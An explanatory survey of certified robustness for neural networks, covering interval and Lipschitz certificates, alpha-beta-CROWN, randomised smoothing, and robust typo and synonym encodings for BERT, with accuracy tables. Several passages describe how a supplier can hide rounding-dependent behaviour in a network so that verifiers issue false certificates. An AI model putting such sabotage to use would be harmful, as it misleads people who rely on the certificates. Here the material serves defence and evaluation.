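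The explanation Jovanović and colleagues proposed in 2021 is that tighter bounds are often harder to minimise. Suppose the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 0.99. A tighter method replaces the ReLU with straight lines above and below it, and any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower line. A common rule picks slope 1 if the range extends further above zero than below it, and slope 0 otherwise. Here it picks 0, so the unit's lower limit is 0. If a tiny change in the weights moves the top of the range to 1.01, the slope switches to 1 and the lower limit drops to −1. Training relies on small changes in the weights having small, predictable effects, and this jump breaks that assumption. Interval bounds for the same unit change smoothly, from 0–0.99 to 0–1.01.

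Some tight relaxations avoid such jumps, but their bounds depend on the weights in complicated ways that also make training harder. Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021 that interval bounds are limited too: for any network that classifies just three points, there is some true statement about its robustness at those points that they cannot prove. A developer who insists on a complete interval proof therefore rules out some robust networks.

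### Mixing attacks with bounds

Since about 2022, the more successful methods have trained models on a loss between the one an attack finds and the higher one computed from interval bounds.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced, takes a weighted average of the two:

loss = α × (interval loss) + (1 − α) × (attack loss)

If an attack finds a loss of 0.4 and the intervals give an upper bound of 3.0, setting α to 0.1 gives a combined loss of 0.66. SABR, from Müller and colleagues, uses a smaller box instead. It runs a PGD attack to find a harmful version of the image, draws a box around it with a fraction τ of the full radius, and pushes that box through the network as intervals. Setting τ to 1 gives ordinary interval training, and setting it to 0 shrinks the box to a point, which gives adversarial training. Small boxes produce much narrower intervals, so keeping the intervals narrow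 reduces the network's accuracy less.

Neither loss is guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, so a low value during training doesn't prove that the network is robust. To prove that, a program has to check the trained network over the full norm ball.

### Checking the finished network

A leading program for this is alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with a method called branch and bound. A network with one input shows how it works. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1 and the correct class leads by

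margin = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1

When x is negative, both units are off and the margin is 0.1. When x is positive, the margin is x + 0.1. It is therefore never below 0.1, but the simpler methods cannot prove that it is even positive:

| Method | Proved lower limit on the margin |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds | −0.9 |
| Straight lines, lower slope 1 | −1.9 |
| Straight lines, lower slope 0 | −0.9 |
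| Straight lines, lower slope ¼ | −0.4 |
| Straight lines after splitting at x = 0 | 0.1 |

The slope of the lower line is the "alpha" in the program's name, and the program searches for the slope that gives the best limit. In this example, no slope gives a limit above −0.4, because the lines leave a gap around the bend in each ReLU. Better optimisation of this kind of relaxation doesn't help much on real networks either. In 2019 Salman and colleagues solved the triangle relaxation exactly for many images. This took a great deal of computation and closed little of the gap between what attacks found and what faster methods could prove.

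Splitting the problem at zero removes the gap, because on each side each unit is either always on or always off, so the lines fit exactly. For image classifiers, verifiers usually split on units rather than pixels, with one case where an unstable unit is on and one where it is off. The "beta" refers to extra multipliers that bring this on-or-off information into the bound.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe the usual order of work:

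1. Run a PGD attack. If it finds a change that breaks the requirement, stop and report it.
2. Calculate straight-line bounds once for the whole region. If they prove the requirement, stop.
3. Otherwise split the region into smaller cases and calculate bounds for each. Keep splitting the cases that remain unproved.
4. If time runs out first, report that the result is inconclusive.

Calculating the bounds once takes about as long as an ordinary backward pass, and a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of cases at once. But if many units are unstable, the program can still run out of time before proving that a robust network is robust.

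Branch and bound helps much more when the maximum change is small. On CIFAR-10 with a maximum change of 2/255, De Palma and colleagues certified 51.35% of test images with bounds alone and 63.24% with branch and bound. At 8/255, the figures were 34.64% and 35.44%.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Kaulen and colleagues retuned four kinds of interval-based training on the same seven-layer network and checked the results with alpha-beta-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives some of the best settings they found. All radii are maximum-change radii. CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and straight-line bounds for the final scores.

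| Radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Intervals alone | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| 8/255 | Intervals alone | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.18% | 35.27% |

The 64.54% is the highest certified accuracy at 2/255 in their comparison with earlier interval-based work. At 8/255, De Palma and colleagues still have the highest, 35.44%, with a clean accuracy of 53.35%.

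In 2018 the best cascade of Wong and colleagues had certified and clean accuracies of about 29% each at 8/255. Since then, certified accuracy at that radius has risen by only about six points and clean accuracy by about 25. Clean accuracy is still very low, with almost half of unaltered images misclassified, so these classifiers have few uses even with proofs. The 2024 record network of Bartoldson and colleagues, which used adversarial training for the same radius, classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. The certified results at 2/255 are closer to being useful, but they cover only changes of up to two colour steps, which are far smaller than a person could notice.

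### Has certified training really improved?

Every certified training method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and researchers have usually published one result for each method. If one network has higher clean accuracy and another has higher certified accuracy, the difference reflects the chosen settings more than the methods. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of results for which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They used an automated search to try 300 combinations of settings for each method on each test.

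Older methods were much better than their published results suggested. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP originally had a clean accuracy of 71.52% and a certified accuracy of 53.97%. Retuning raised these to 76.78% and 59.86%. One reason for the gap was that later researchers had dropped an important step, the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the interval loss.

At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front and differed only modestly. Retraining with the same settings but different random seeds changed accuracies by up to half a point, so Kaulen and colleagues ignore smaller differences. The rise in certified accuracy from 34.97% for plain interval training in 2021 to 35.44% for MTL-IBP in 2024 is therefore too small to count, although clean accuracy improved by more than four points. At 2/255, SABR and MTL-IBP are clearly better than the older methods. SABR is generally the better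 choice for developers who want higher clean accuracy, while MTL-IBP suits those who want slightly more certified images.

Researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test images, which makes the final scores too high. Kaulen and colleagues did the same for their main results, to make them comparable with earlier ones. They then repeated the search on CIFAR-10, choosing the settings on a held-out fifth of the training images. Test results were worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. Some of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on, but the accuracies in the table are probably somewhat too high, and the share of new images that could be certified is likely to be lower. The certificates for individual test images are still valid.

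Verification also takes a lot of computation. Verifying the selected SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours in total. Cutting the time limit to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 227 hours and left the Pareto front unchanged, so Kaulen and colleagues recommend judging methods by what a quick check can prove.

### Networks with a limited rate of change

Another approach avoids the search by limiting how much the network's scores can change. A network is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by some Euclidean distance never moves its list of scores by more than L times that distance. If the correct class leads by a large enough margin, a small change to the input cannot change the prediction.

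For a network with rate L, the certified Euclidean radius is

radius = margin / (√2 × L)

The √2 appears because an attacker can lower the correct class's score and raise a rival's at the same time. If the scores can move by a total distance d, the most efficient attack moves each of the two by d/√2, which reduces the margin by 2d/√2 = √2 × d. For a network with rate 1 and a margin of 0.3, the certified radius is 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. Once the developer knows L, certifying an image takes one run of the network.

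It is hard to find a small L that is certain to be valid. The rate of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' rates (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*), so ten layers with a rate of 2 each have a combined rate of at most 1,024. The true rate may be far lower, because consecutive layers rarely stretch the same direction most.

Developers avoid this by building layers that preserve distances. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects its input, so its rate is exactly 1, and applying any number of them in sequence keeps the rate at 1. Developers combine these matrices with simple non-linear steps that have a rate of at most 1, such as taking the absolute value of some of the numbers.

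Multiplying all the scores by ten does not change robustness, because it multiplies both the margin and L by ten, but it does affect training. With a rate of 1, the scores may be too close together for the network to express confidence, and the loss then pushes it towards a poor compromise. In one experiment in *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), a network needed a rate of about 32 for its stated confidence to match how often it was right. A lower rate generally gives more robustness and less accuracy, because the network cannot switch sharply between classes whose images lie close together. The paper's method adjusts the rate during training until confidence and accuracy match, so developers don't have to find it by trial and error.

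### LipNeXt and ImageNet

Lipschitz networks long did badly on ImageNet, partly because keeping large matrices orthogonal takes a lot of computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced this computation enough to train networks with up to two billion weights. Earlier methods trained an ordinary matrix and converted it to an orthogonal one at each step. LipNeXt starts with an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at each step, so it stays orthogonal. Calculating the rotation exactly would be slow, so LipNeXt uses a short formula that is accurate enough when the steps are small, and corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the data.

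The network also needs to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image, which convolutions usually do. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly changes the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction and uses orthogonal matrices to mix them with the rest.

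The table gives the ImageNet results with Euclidean radii. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the two radii, so the two sets of LipNeXt figures come from different networks.

| Network | Weights | Generated training images | Euclidean radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
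| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many weights as BRONet but certifies only half a percentage point more of the test images at radius 36/255, although BRONet also trained on generated images. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is nearly five points higher. At radius 1 its lead in certified accuracy is larger, but it still leaves more than three quarters of the test images uncertified.

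Larger networks do seem to perform better. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers four times wider raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Adding layers beyond 64 had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10, a LipNeXt network with 512 million weights and generated training images reached 92.7% clean accuracy. Its certified accuracy was 81.7% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255.

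These figures are not comparable with those for interval-trained networks, which use maximum-change radii. A 224 × 224 colour photograph contains 150,528 numbers. Changing every one by a single step out of 255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.5, so even the larger certificate, with a radius of 1, doesn't cover that change. Either kind of norm ball may also fail to match the changes that matter in practice.

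### Randomised smoothing

Yang and colleagues used random noise to limit the average loss under attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter had already used it in 2019 to certify individual answers. They make many copies of an image, add random noise to the pixels of each copy, run the network on every copy, and return the most common answer. The certificate applies to that answer, not to the network's answer on the original image.

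Let p₁ be the probability that the network gives the most common answer on a noisy copy, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. If the noise has standard deviation σ, no change within the following Euclidean radius can alter the result:

radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

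The proof is based on the most fragile network that could have produced those probabilities. In this example, that network has a flat boundary between the right answer and the wrong one. The original image lies 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, so 90% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side. If an attacker moves the image straight towards the boundary, that share falls to 50% after a distance of 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. No other network with the same probabilities can lose its majority after a smaller change. The proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it works for designs that are far too large or complicated for interval bounds.

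Nobody can calculate p₁ exactly, so the tester uses a sample to estimate a lower bound for it. The certificate therefore holds only with high probability, such as 99.9%. Suppose σ is 0.5, the acceptable risk of error is 0.1%, and the model gives the same answer for all 1,000 noisy copies. The tester can conclude only that p₁ is at least about 99.3%, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 10,000 copies, again all given the same answer, the radius would rise only to 1.60.

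Hu and colleagues, whose LipNeXt is a rival method, object that smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs to certify each image, and that even a 0.1% risk of a false certificate is unacceptable for security. The number of runs is a serious problem for any system that has to respond quickly, and it is why most researchers test smoothing on 1,000 images or fewer. The risk of a false certificate is a weaker objection, because a tester can reduce it by running the model on more copies of the image, and rounding can also make other methods' certificates false.

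More noise gives larger radii if the network can still recognise the picture, but a σ of 0.5 is half the entire brightness range. In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model to remove the noise from each copy before passing it to an existing classifier. They certified 71% of ImageNet test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. That is a strong result, but the method runs two large models on every copy.

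### A proof about a different network

Interval bounds, branch and bound and Lipschitz certificates usually assume exact arithmetic. A computer rounds after almost every operation, so the network people use differs slightly from the one analysed. Single precision, the usual 32-bit format, keeps about seven significant digits. In that format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, calculated from left to right, is 0 because the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴. In the 64-bit format it is 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both formats.

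Verifiers often allow for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that this makes their results correct for the exact formula, but not necessarily for the program that runs. To show that the difference matters, they built networks with a hidden unit that computes a sum like the one above. The unit's output depends on the computer's number format or order of addition, and under the chosen conditions it causes the rest of the network to misclassify nearly everything. One network for handwritten digits was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another network's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when it processed ten images at a time instead of one.

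None of the verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested was sound for networks as deployed. Each one, including an earlier version of alpha-beta-CROWN, missed some of the behaviour hidden in the test networks. These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and nobody would expect ordinary training to produce one. But someone who downloads a network with its certificate has no protection against a supplier who built it this way.

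Szász and colleagues don't offer a repaired verifier. They argue that such a verifier would have to make strong assumptions about the computer, ideally that it always adds numbers in the same known order. The verifier could then follow that order with the same precision and rounding rules. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible alternative, because its rounding errors are easier to limit.

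### Adding rounding to the certificate

Lipschitz certificates might be less exposed to this problem, because they usually overestimate how fast the scores can change, which leaves some slack. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this on a certifier whose own calculations were exact and came with a computer-checked proof. For three normally trained image classifiers, the certifier issued false certificates, but only at Euclidean radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii people would use, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no false certificate for any test image.

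Murray then tested what a malicious supplier could do. In the handwritten-digit network, Murray added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but on a real computer the large numbers cause large rounding errors. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. The same method produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued.

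The repair is to add the rounding error to the test. The certifier approves an image only if

margin > rate × radius + rounding error at the image + largest rounding error in the norm ball

This rate is an upper bound on how fast the margin between two particular classes can change, so it already includes the √2. Murray used a proof assistant to prove bounds on the two error terms. The new certifier rejected every false certificate the searches had found, and it takes a few milliseconds per image.

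The stricter test also rejects some robust images. The table gives certified accuracy for networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. For the last column, the certifier also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic to measure the actual size of the errors and internal values, which lets it use tighter limits.

| Test and Euclidean radius | Assuming exact arithmetic | With rounding | With rounding, after 64-bit measurement |
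|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing), 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The stricter test lowers certified accuracy only slightly on the first two collections. On CIFAR-10 it removes more than half of the certified accuracy, and using the measurements recovers a little over half of that loss. CIFAR-10 images contain more numbers and the certified radius is smaller, so the rounding terms are large compared with the change the certificate has to cover.

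ERAN, an older verifier that can also allow for rounding in the network, does much worse in 32-bit arithmetic. It certifies maximum changes, so its figures are not directly comparable with Murray's, but each tool can be measured against its own results in exact arithmetic. By that measure, Murray's certifier keeps 76.6% of its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ERAN keeps 7.3%, even though Murray adjusted ERAN to undercount its rounding errors. Neither tool loses any certified accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic, so a developer who can accept slower calculations could avoid most of the loss by running the network in 64-bit.

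Murray's guarantee assumes that the computer follows the standard rounding rules at every operation. It doesn't yet cover the combined operations and special hardware routines that make large networks fast, and the certifier is an ordinary Python program without a formal proof of correctness. The certifier also cannot certify anything in 16-bit arithmetic. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits than the one Murray tested. If a network also runs in bfloat16, a Lipschitz certificate that assumes exact arithmetic has no guarantee comparable to Murray's.

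## How do robust encodings remove typos before the model sees them?

A robust encoding translates the input into codes before it reaches the network, so a developer can build the encoding once and reuse it for new tasks. Jones and colleagues built one for typos and used it unchanged on six language tasks. Adversarial and certified training instead build robustness into a network's weights, so a developer has to repeat the training for every new task.

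### Why correcting typos is not enough

A more obvious defence is to correct the typos first. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) put a spelling network in front of the classifier. The network represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered collection of the letters in between, then predicts the intended word using the rest of the sentence. Their attacker could swap, drop or add letters, or replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, but only in the interior of words with at least four letters.

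One such change per review lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%, and the corrector raised it to 75.0%. Two changes lowered it to 24.6%, and the corrector raised it to 68.0%. Adversarial training barely helped against one change, with 47.0% accuracy, and did not help against two, with 20.2%. People judged that 48 out of 50 successfully attacked reviews still expressed the same opinion.

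Pruthi and colleagues found that a less accurate spelling corrector could be a better defence. Their spelling network often encountered words outside its vocabulary, and they tried several ways of handling them. Passing these words to a second network, trained on more reviews, gave the lowest error rate, 6.9% of words. Replacing them all with the word "a" raised the error rate to 10.6% but made BERT more robust, because it reduced the number of different outputs an attacker can produce, which they called sensitivity. For every 100 misspelt versions of a sentence, the second network produced about 15 distinct outputs and the replacement with "a" about 11. With fewer outputs to choose from, an attacker is less likely to find one that the classifier gets wrong.

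A corrector of this kind still offers no guarantee. Its guess for one word depends on the others, so a typo in "movie" may change its guess for "miserable". A tester would have to run the corrector on every combination of typos to find the worst case.

### Stability and fidelity

Jones and colleagues encode each word without looking at the rest of the sentence. They divide 100,000 frequent English words into clusters. All the words in a cluster share a code, which is the cluster's most frequent word, so BERT still receives ordinary English.

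The clusters have to balance stability and fidelity. An encoding is stable if a sentence and its misspelt versions receive the same code, or very few codes. It has fidelity if the codes preserve enough of the original for a classifier to do its task. Giving every sentence the same code would be perfectly stable but useless for classification, while leaving every sentence unchanged would have perfect fidelity but remove no typos.

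The aims conflict because different words can have the same typo. An attacker who is allowed one change per word, leaving the first and last letters alone, can turn both "at" and "abet" into "aet". If "at" and "abet" have different codes, "aet" can match only one of them, so the typo changes the code of at least one word.

### Linking words that share a typo

To find these conflicts, Jones and colleagues draw a graph in which each listed word is a point and a line joins any two words that share a typo. Lines can only join words with the same first and last letters. "At" and "about" share no typo because their lengths differ too much for one change to each to produce the same string. But "abet" shares "aet" with "at" and "abot" with "about", so two lines connect all three words.

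Their first method, connected-component encoding, puts all the words in such a chain into one cluster. A listed word and all its typos always receive the same code, so the encoding is as stable as possible. Fidelity suffers because chains can join words with very different meanings. For example, "loved" and "lived" both become "lved" when they lose their first vowel, so a classifier of film reviews can no longer tell them apart.

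If a string is not on the list but is a typo of one or more listed words, the encoder gives it the code of the most frequent of those words, so "aet" becomes "at". All other unlisted strings share one code for unknown words. For BERT, this code is the marker that normally stands for a hidden word.

Unknown words can make even connected-component encoding unstable. Suppose the list contains only "at", "about" and "abet". "Abbot" is more than one change away from all three, so it gets the unknown-word code. If an attacker drops one "b", it becomes "abot" and gets the code for "about".

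### Choosing which words to merge

Connected-component encoding merges "at" and "about", two very common words, just because the rare word "abet" lies between them. The second method, agglomerative clustering, keeps words apart where the gain in fidelity is worth a small loss of stability. It gives each set of clusters a score for each aim:

stability = − the sum over words of [ frequency × number of codes that the word and its typos can receive ]

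fidelity = − the sum over words of [ frequency × squared distance between the word and its cluster's average ]

objective = γ × fidelity + (1 − γ) × stability

The distance calculation represents each word as a list with a 1 in that word's position and zeros everywhere else. The cluster's average gives more weight to frequent words. The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. The program starts with every word in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the pair of linked clusters whose merger raises the objective most. It stops when no merger would raise the objective.

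Suppose "at", "about" and "abet" have frequencies of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each has its own cluster. Shared typos go to the more frequent word, so "at" and all its typos get one code, and "about" and all its typos get another. But "abet" can get three codes: its own, that of "at" when mistyped as "aet", and that of "about" when mistyped as "abot". Stability is therefore −(0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) = −1.2. Fidelity is 0, its highest possible value.

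Joining "about" and "abet" reduces the codes for "abet" to two and raises stability to −1.1. The cluster's average is three quarters "about" and one quarter "abet". The squared distance from that average is 0.125 for "about" and 1.125 for "abet", so fidelity falls to −(0.3 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 1.125) = −0.15. With γ = 0.3, the possible results are:

| Clusters | Stability | Fidelity | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
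| All three words together | −1.0 | −0.540 | −0.862 |
| Each word separate | −1.2 | 0 | −0.840 |
| "at" with "abet"; "about" separate | −1.1 | −0.171 | −0.821 |
| "about" with "abet"; "at" separate | −1.1 | −0.150 | −0.815 |

The program joins "about" and "abet". It stops there because adding "at" would lower the objective to −0.862. The encoder now turns "to abet a crime" into "to about a crime". A sentence containing "abet" has two possible encodings, but typos in the more common words "about" and "at" can't change their codes.

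Merging two single words with frequencies a and b lowers fidelity by 2ab/(a + b), which is always less than twice the smaller frequency. Merging a rare word with a common one therefore has little effect on fidelity. This matches what happens in training, where the shared code mostly replaces the common word, so the classifier learns to treat the code as that word. Accuracy falls mainly on the few sentences that contain the rare word.

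In this example, the program would merge all three words if γ were below about 0.20 and keep them all apart if it were above 0.40. On film reviews, Jones and colleagues found that raising γ increased clean accuracy but also widened the gap between clean and robust accuracy, which rose at first and then fell. They chose 0.3 because it gave the highest robust accuracy on reviews set aside for the purpose, and they used the resulting clusters for all six tasks.

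### Counting codes instead of sentences

With most defences, a tester can only find an upper bound on robust accuracy using attacks or a lower bound using proofs. With a robust encoding, the tester can often compute robust accuracy exactly, because the classifier receives only each sentence's code and must give the same answer for any two misspelt sentences that share a code.

The tester goes through three steps:

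1. List each word's allowed typos and look up their codes.
2. Combine these codes in every possible way to get all the encodings of the sentence.
3. Run the classifier on each encoding, and count the sentence as robust only if every answer is correct.

"The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 allowed variants, but the encoder treats each word separately, so finding the possible codes takes only 78 + 182 + 78 + 390 = 728 lookups. If "movie" and its typos have two codes, "miserable" and its typos have three, and the other words have one each, the sentence has 2 × 3 = 6 encodings. Running the classifier on those six encodings is enough to determine its output for every variant.

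Real sentences often have even fewer encodings. With agglomerative clusters, 66% of the film reviews had just one encoding, as did 46% of inputs on average across the six tasks. Only 0.009% of the test examples had more than 10,000 encodings. Jones and colleagues counted these as failures without checking them, so the reported robust accuracy may be very slightly too low.

The tester only has to run the classifier, so the procedure works regardless of how the classifier is built. This is a large advantage over interval bounds, which nobody could usefully apply to BERT at the time. The tester can also count encodings for a weaker attacker who can alter only a few words. In each of the six tasks, an attacker who could misspell four words per input did as much damage as one who could misspell them all.

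### Results on six tasks

The tasks come from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The model must decide whether a film review is positive (SST-2), whether two sentences (MRPC) or two questions (QQP) mean the same thing, whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE), and whether a sentence contains the answer to a question (QNLI). The table compares plain BERT, BERT with the typo corrector, and BERT with agglomerative encodings.

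| Task | Plain BERT, clean | Corrector, clean | Corrector, under attack | Encoding, clean | Encoding, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8% | 89.6% | 53.2% | 83.1% | 80.7% |
| MRPC | 87.7% | 80.9% | 30.1% | 83.8% | 80.9% |
| QQP | 91.3% | 87.6% | 52.0% | 85.0% | 81.4% |
| MNLI | 84.6% | 75.9% | 23.0% | 69.1% | 62.8% |
| QNLI | 88.6% | 80.5% | 32.3% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| RTE | 71.1% | 54.9% | 21.3% | 59.2% | 49.8% |
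| Average | 86.2% | 78.2% | 35.3% | 76.1% | 71.3% |

The encoding's average robust accuracy is 71.3%, 36 points above the corrector's 35.3% accuracy under attack. The true lead is probably larger, because the attack tried only a handful of typos per word, so the corrector's robust accuracy is likely to be well below 35.3%. On film reviews, the encoding scored 80.7% even against typos in every word, which beats the 75.0% that Pruthi and colleagues reported against a single typo.

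We know the encoded model's exact worst-case accuracy, so we can measure how far an attack overestimates it. The same limited search gave an average accuracy of 73.4%, about two points too high.

The encoding lowers clean accuracy by about 10 points on average. The loss ranges from 3.9 points on MRPC to 15.5 on MNLI, where accuracy falls from 84.6% to 69.1%. On RTE, robust accuracy is 49.8%, about what a classifier would get by always giving the same one of the two possible answers. Connected-component encoding does slightly worse overall, with 72.7% clean and 70.0% robust accuracy, which is surprisingly good for a method that merges so many words.

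### Scrambled letters

Jones and colleagues also built an encoding to defend against an attacker who can rearrange all the letters of a word except the first and last. An attack that searched for harmful rearrangements lowered plain BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%. With the encoding, clean accuracy and robust accuracy were both 81.4%.

The two figures are equal because scrambling never changes a word's first letter, last letter or collection of inner letters. These determine the word's cluster, so the attacker cannot move any word out of its cluster, even if the word is not on the list. Few English words share a cluster under this rule, though "form" and "from" do. Typos are harder to handle because they can link words with different letters in a chain. For example, "at" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" is linked in turn to "about".

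### What the encoding gives up

The encoder ignores the surrounding words and always picks the most frequent match, whereas a person reading "we talked abot it" uses those words to work out what the writer meant. Jones and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to using context, but if a word's code depended on its neighbours, one typo could change several codes, and the tester could no longer list the codes for each word separately.

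The encoder can't detect whether a sentence contains typos, so it also merges words in correctly spelt sentences, and later training can't recover the differences between merged words. This probably explains why the loss is so large on MNLI, where the answer can depend on a single word.

Each encoding covers only one kind of change. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, attacked film-review classifiers with a search that finds the most influential positions in a sentence, tries every character there and keeps the most harmful edit. They first kept to the limits that earlier work placed on attackers, then removed them one at a time. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

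| Limit lifted | Against the encoding | Against the typo corrector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96% | 70.34% |
| Words under four letters stay unaltered | 0.96% | 74.61% |
| At most one change per word | 5.46% | 74.09% |
| The last letter stays | 71.72% | 93.91% |
| The first letter stays | 88.93% | 98.58% |
| Only lowercase English letters | 98.09% | 99.22% |
| All of them | 100% | 100% |

The first row agrees with the guarantee, and the encoding does far better there than the corrector. The lower rows show that the encoding gives little protection outside the perturbation set. If an attacker writes "mis3rable", which is not an allowed typo of any listed word, the encoder replaces it with the unknown-word code. The attacker can hide any word from the model this way.

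A developer could enlarge the perturbation set and build new clusters, but that would link more words through shared typos. If the first letter may change, "cat", "bat" and "hat" share typos, and the encoder must either merge them or accept more codes per word. Abad Rocamora and colleagues consider adversarial training more promising. When they trained BERT against their own attack, limited to one edit per sentence, the attack's success rate fell from 64.02% to 20.34% and clean accuracy from 92.43% to 87.20%. That is more clean accuracy than the 83.94% achieved with the encoding, but the robustness was measured with an attack and is not guaranteed. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a variant that builds the harmful change into the loss instead of adding misspelt sentences to the training data.

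### Encoding synonyms

An attacker can also replace words with synonyms, which a spellchecker won't correct. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) gave synonyms a shared code in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*. They used word vectors, lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together, and adjusted them to keep opposites apart. Their program goes through the dictionary from the most to the least frequent word and finds up to ten close neighbours for each. A word without a code takes that of its closest encoded neighbour, or becomes its own code if there is none. Any of its neighbours that still lack a code then get the same one.

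On long film reviews, the encoding lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 92.3% to 89.5%. Three synonym attacks cut plain BERT's accuracy to between 24.5% and 40.7%, but the encoded version stayed at 89.3%. On questions sorted into ten topics, attacks lowered the encoded version's accuracy more, from 76.2% to about 66%.

Clean accuracy fell much less on these tasks than it did with typo encodings on MNLI, partly because these tasks depend less on individual words. When Wang and colleagues replaced a random tenth of the words in news articles with arbitrary ones, a topic classifier lost only 2.4% of its accuracy.

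Words with similar meanings form chains, just as typos do, so two synonyms can end up with different codes, and an attacker can exploit the difference. With a fixed list of allowed synonyms for each word, a tester could count the reachable encodings, as Jones and colleagues did. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy under attack, measured on 200 examples per test.

### Encoding pixels

Researchers tried encodings on images before trying them on typos. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaced each colour value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Together with adversarial training, this appeared to raise accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known attack from 50.00% to 79.16%.

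Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) overturned this result within the year in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Their attack replaced the encoding's sudden steps with smooth ramps when computing the gradient. At a maximum change of 0.031, accuracy fell from 50% to 0% without adversarial training and from 80% to 30% with it. That 30% was below the 47% achieved by adversarial training without the encoding. The adversarially trained network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to resist a stronger one.

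Images designed to fool a different network had lowered the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the attack aimed directly at the defended network had lowered it only to 80%. This was a warning sign. An attacker with full knowledge of a network should do at least as well as one without it, so the direct attack must have been missing harmful changes.

The encoding gave so little protection because small changes to an image could still alter many of its codes. A change of 0.031 can't alter the code for 0.66, but it can push 0.68 past 0.7, which adds another 1 to its code. With ten levels, about 56% of the range lies within 0.031 of a step. If colour values were spread evenly, an attacker could change the codes of about 1,700 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

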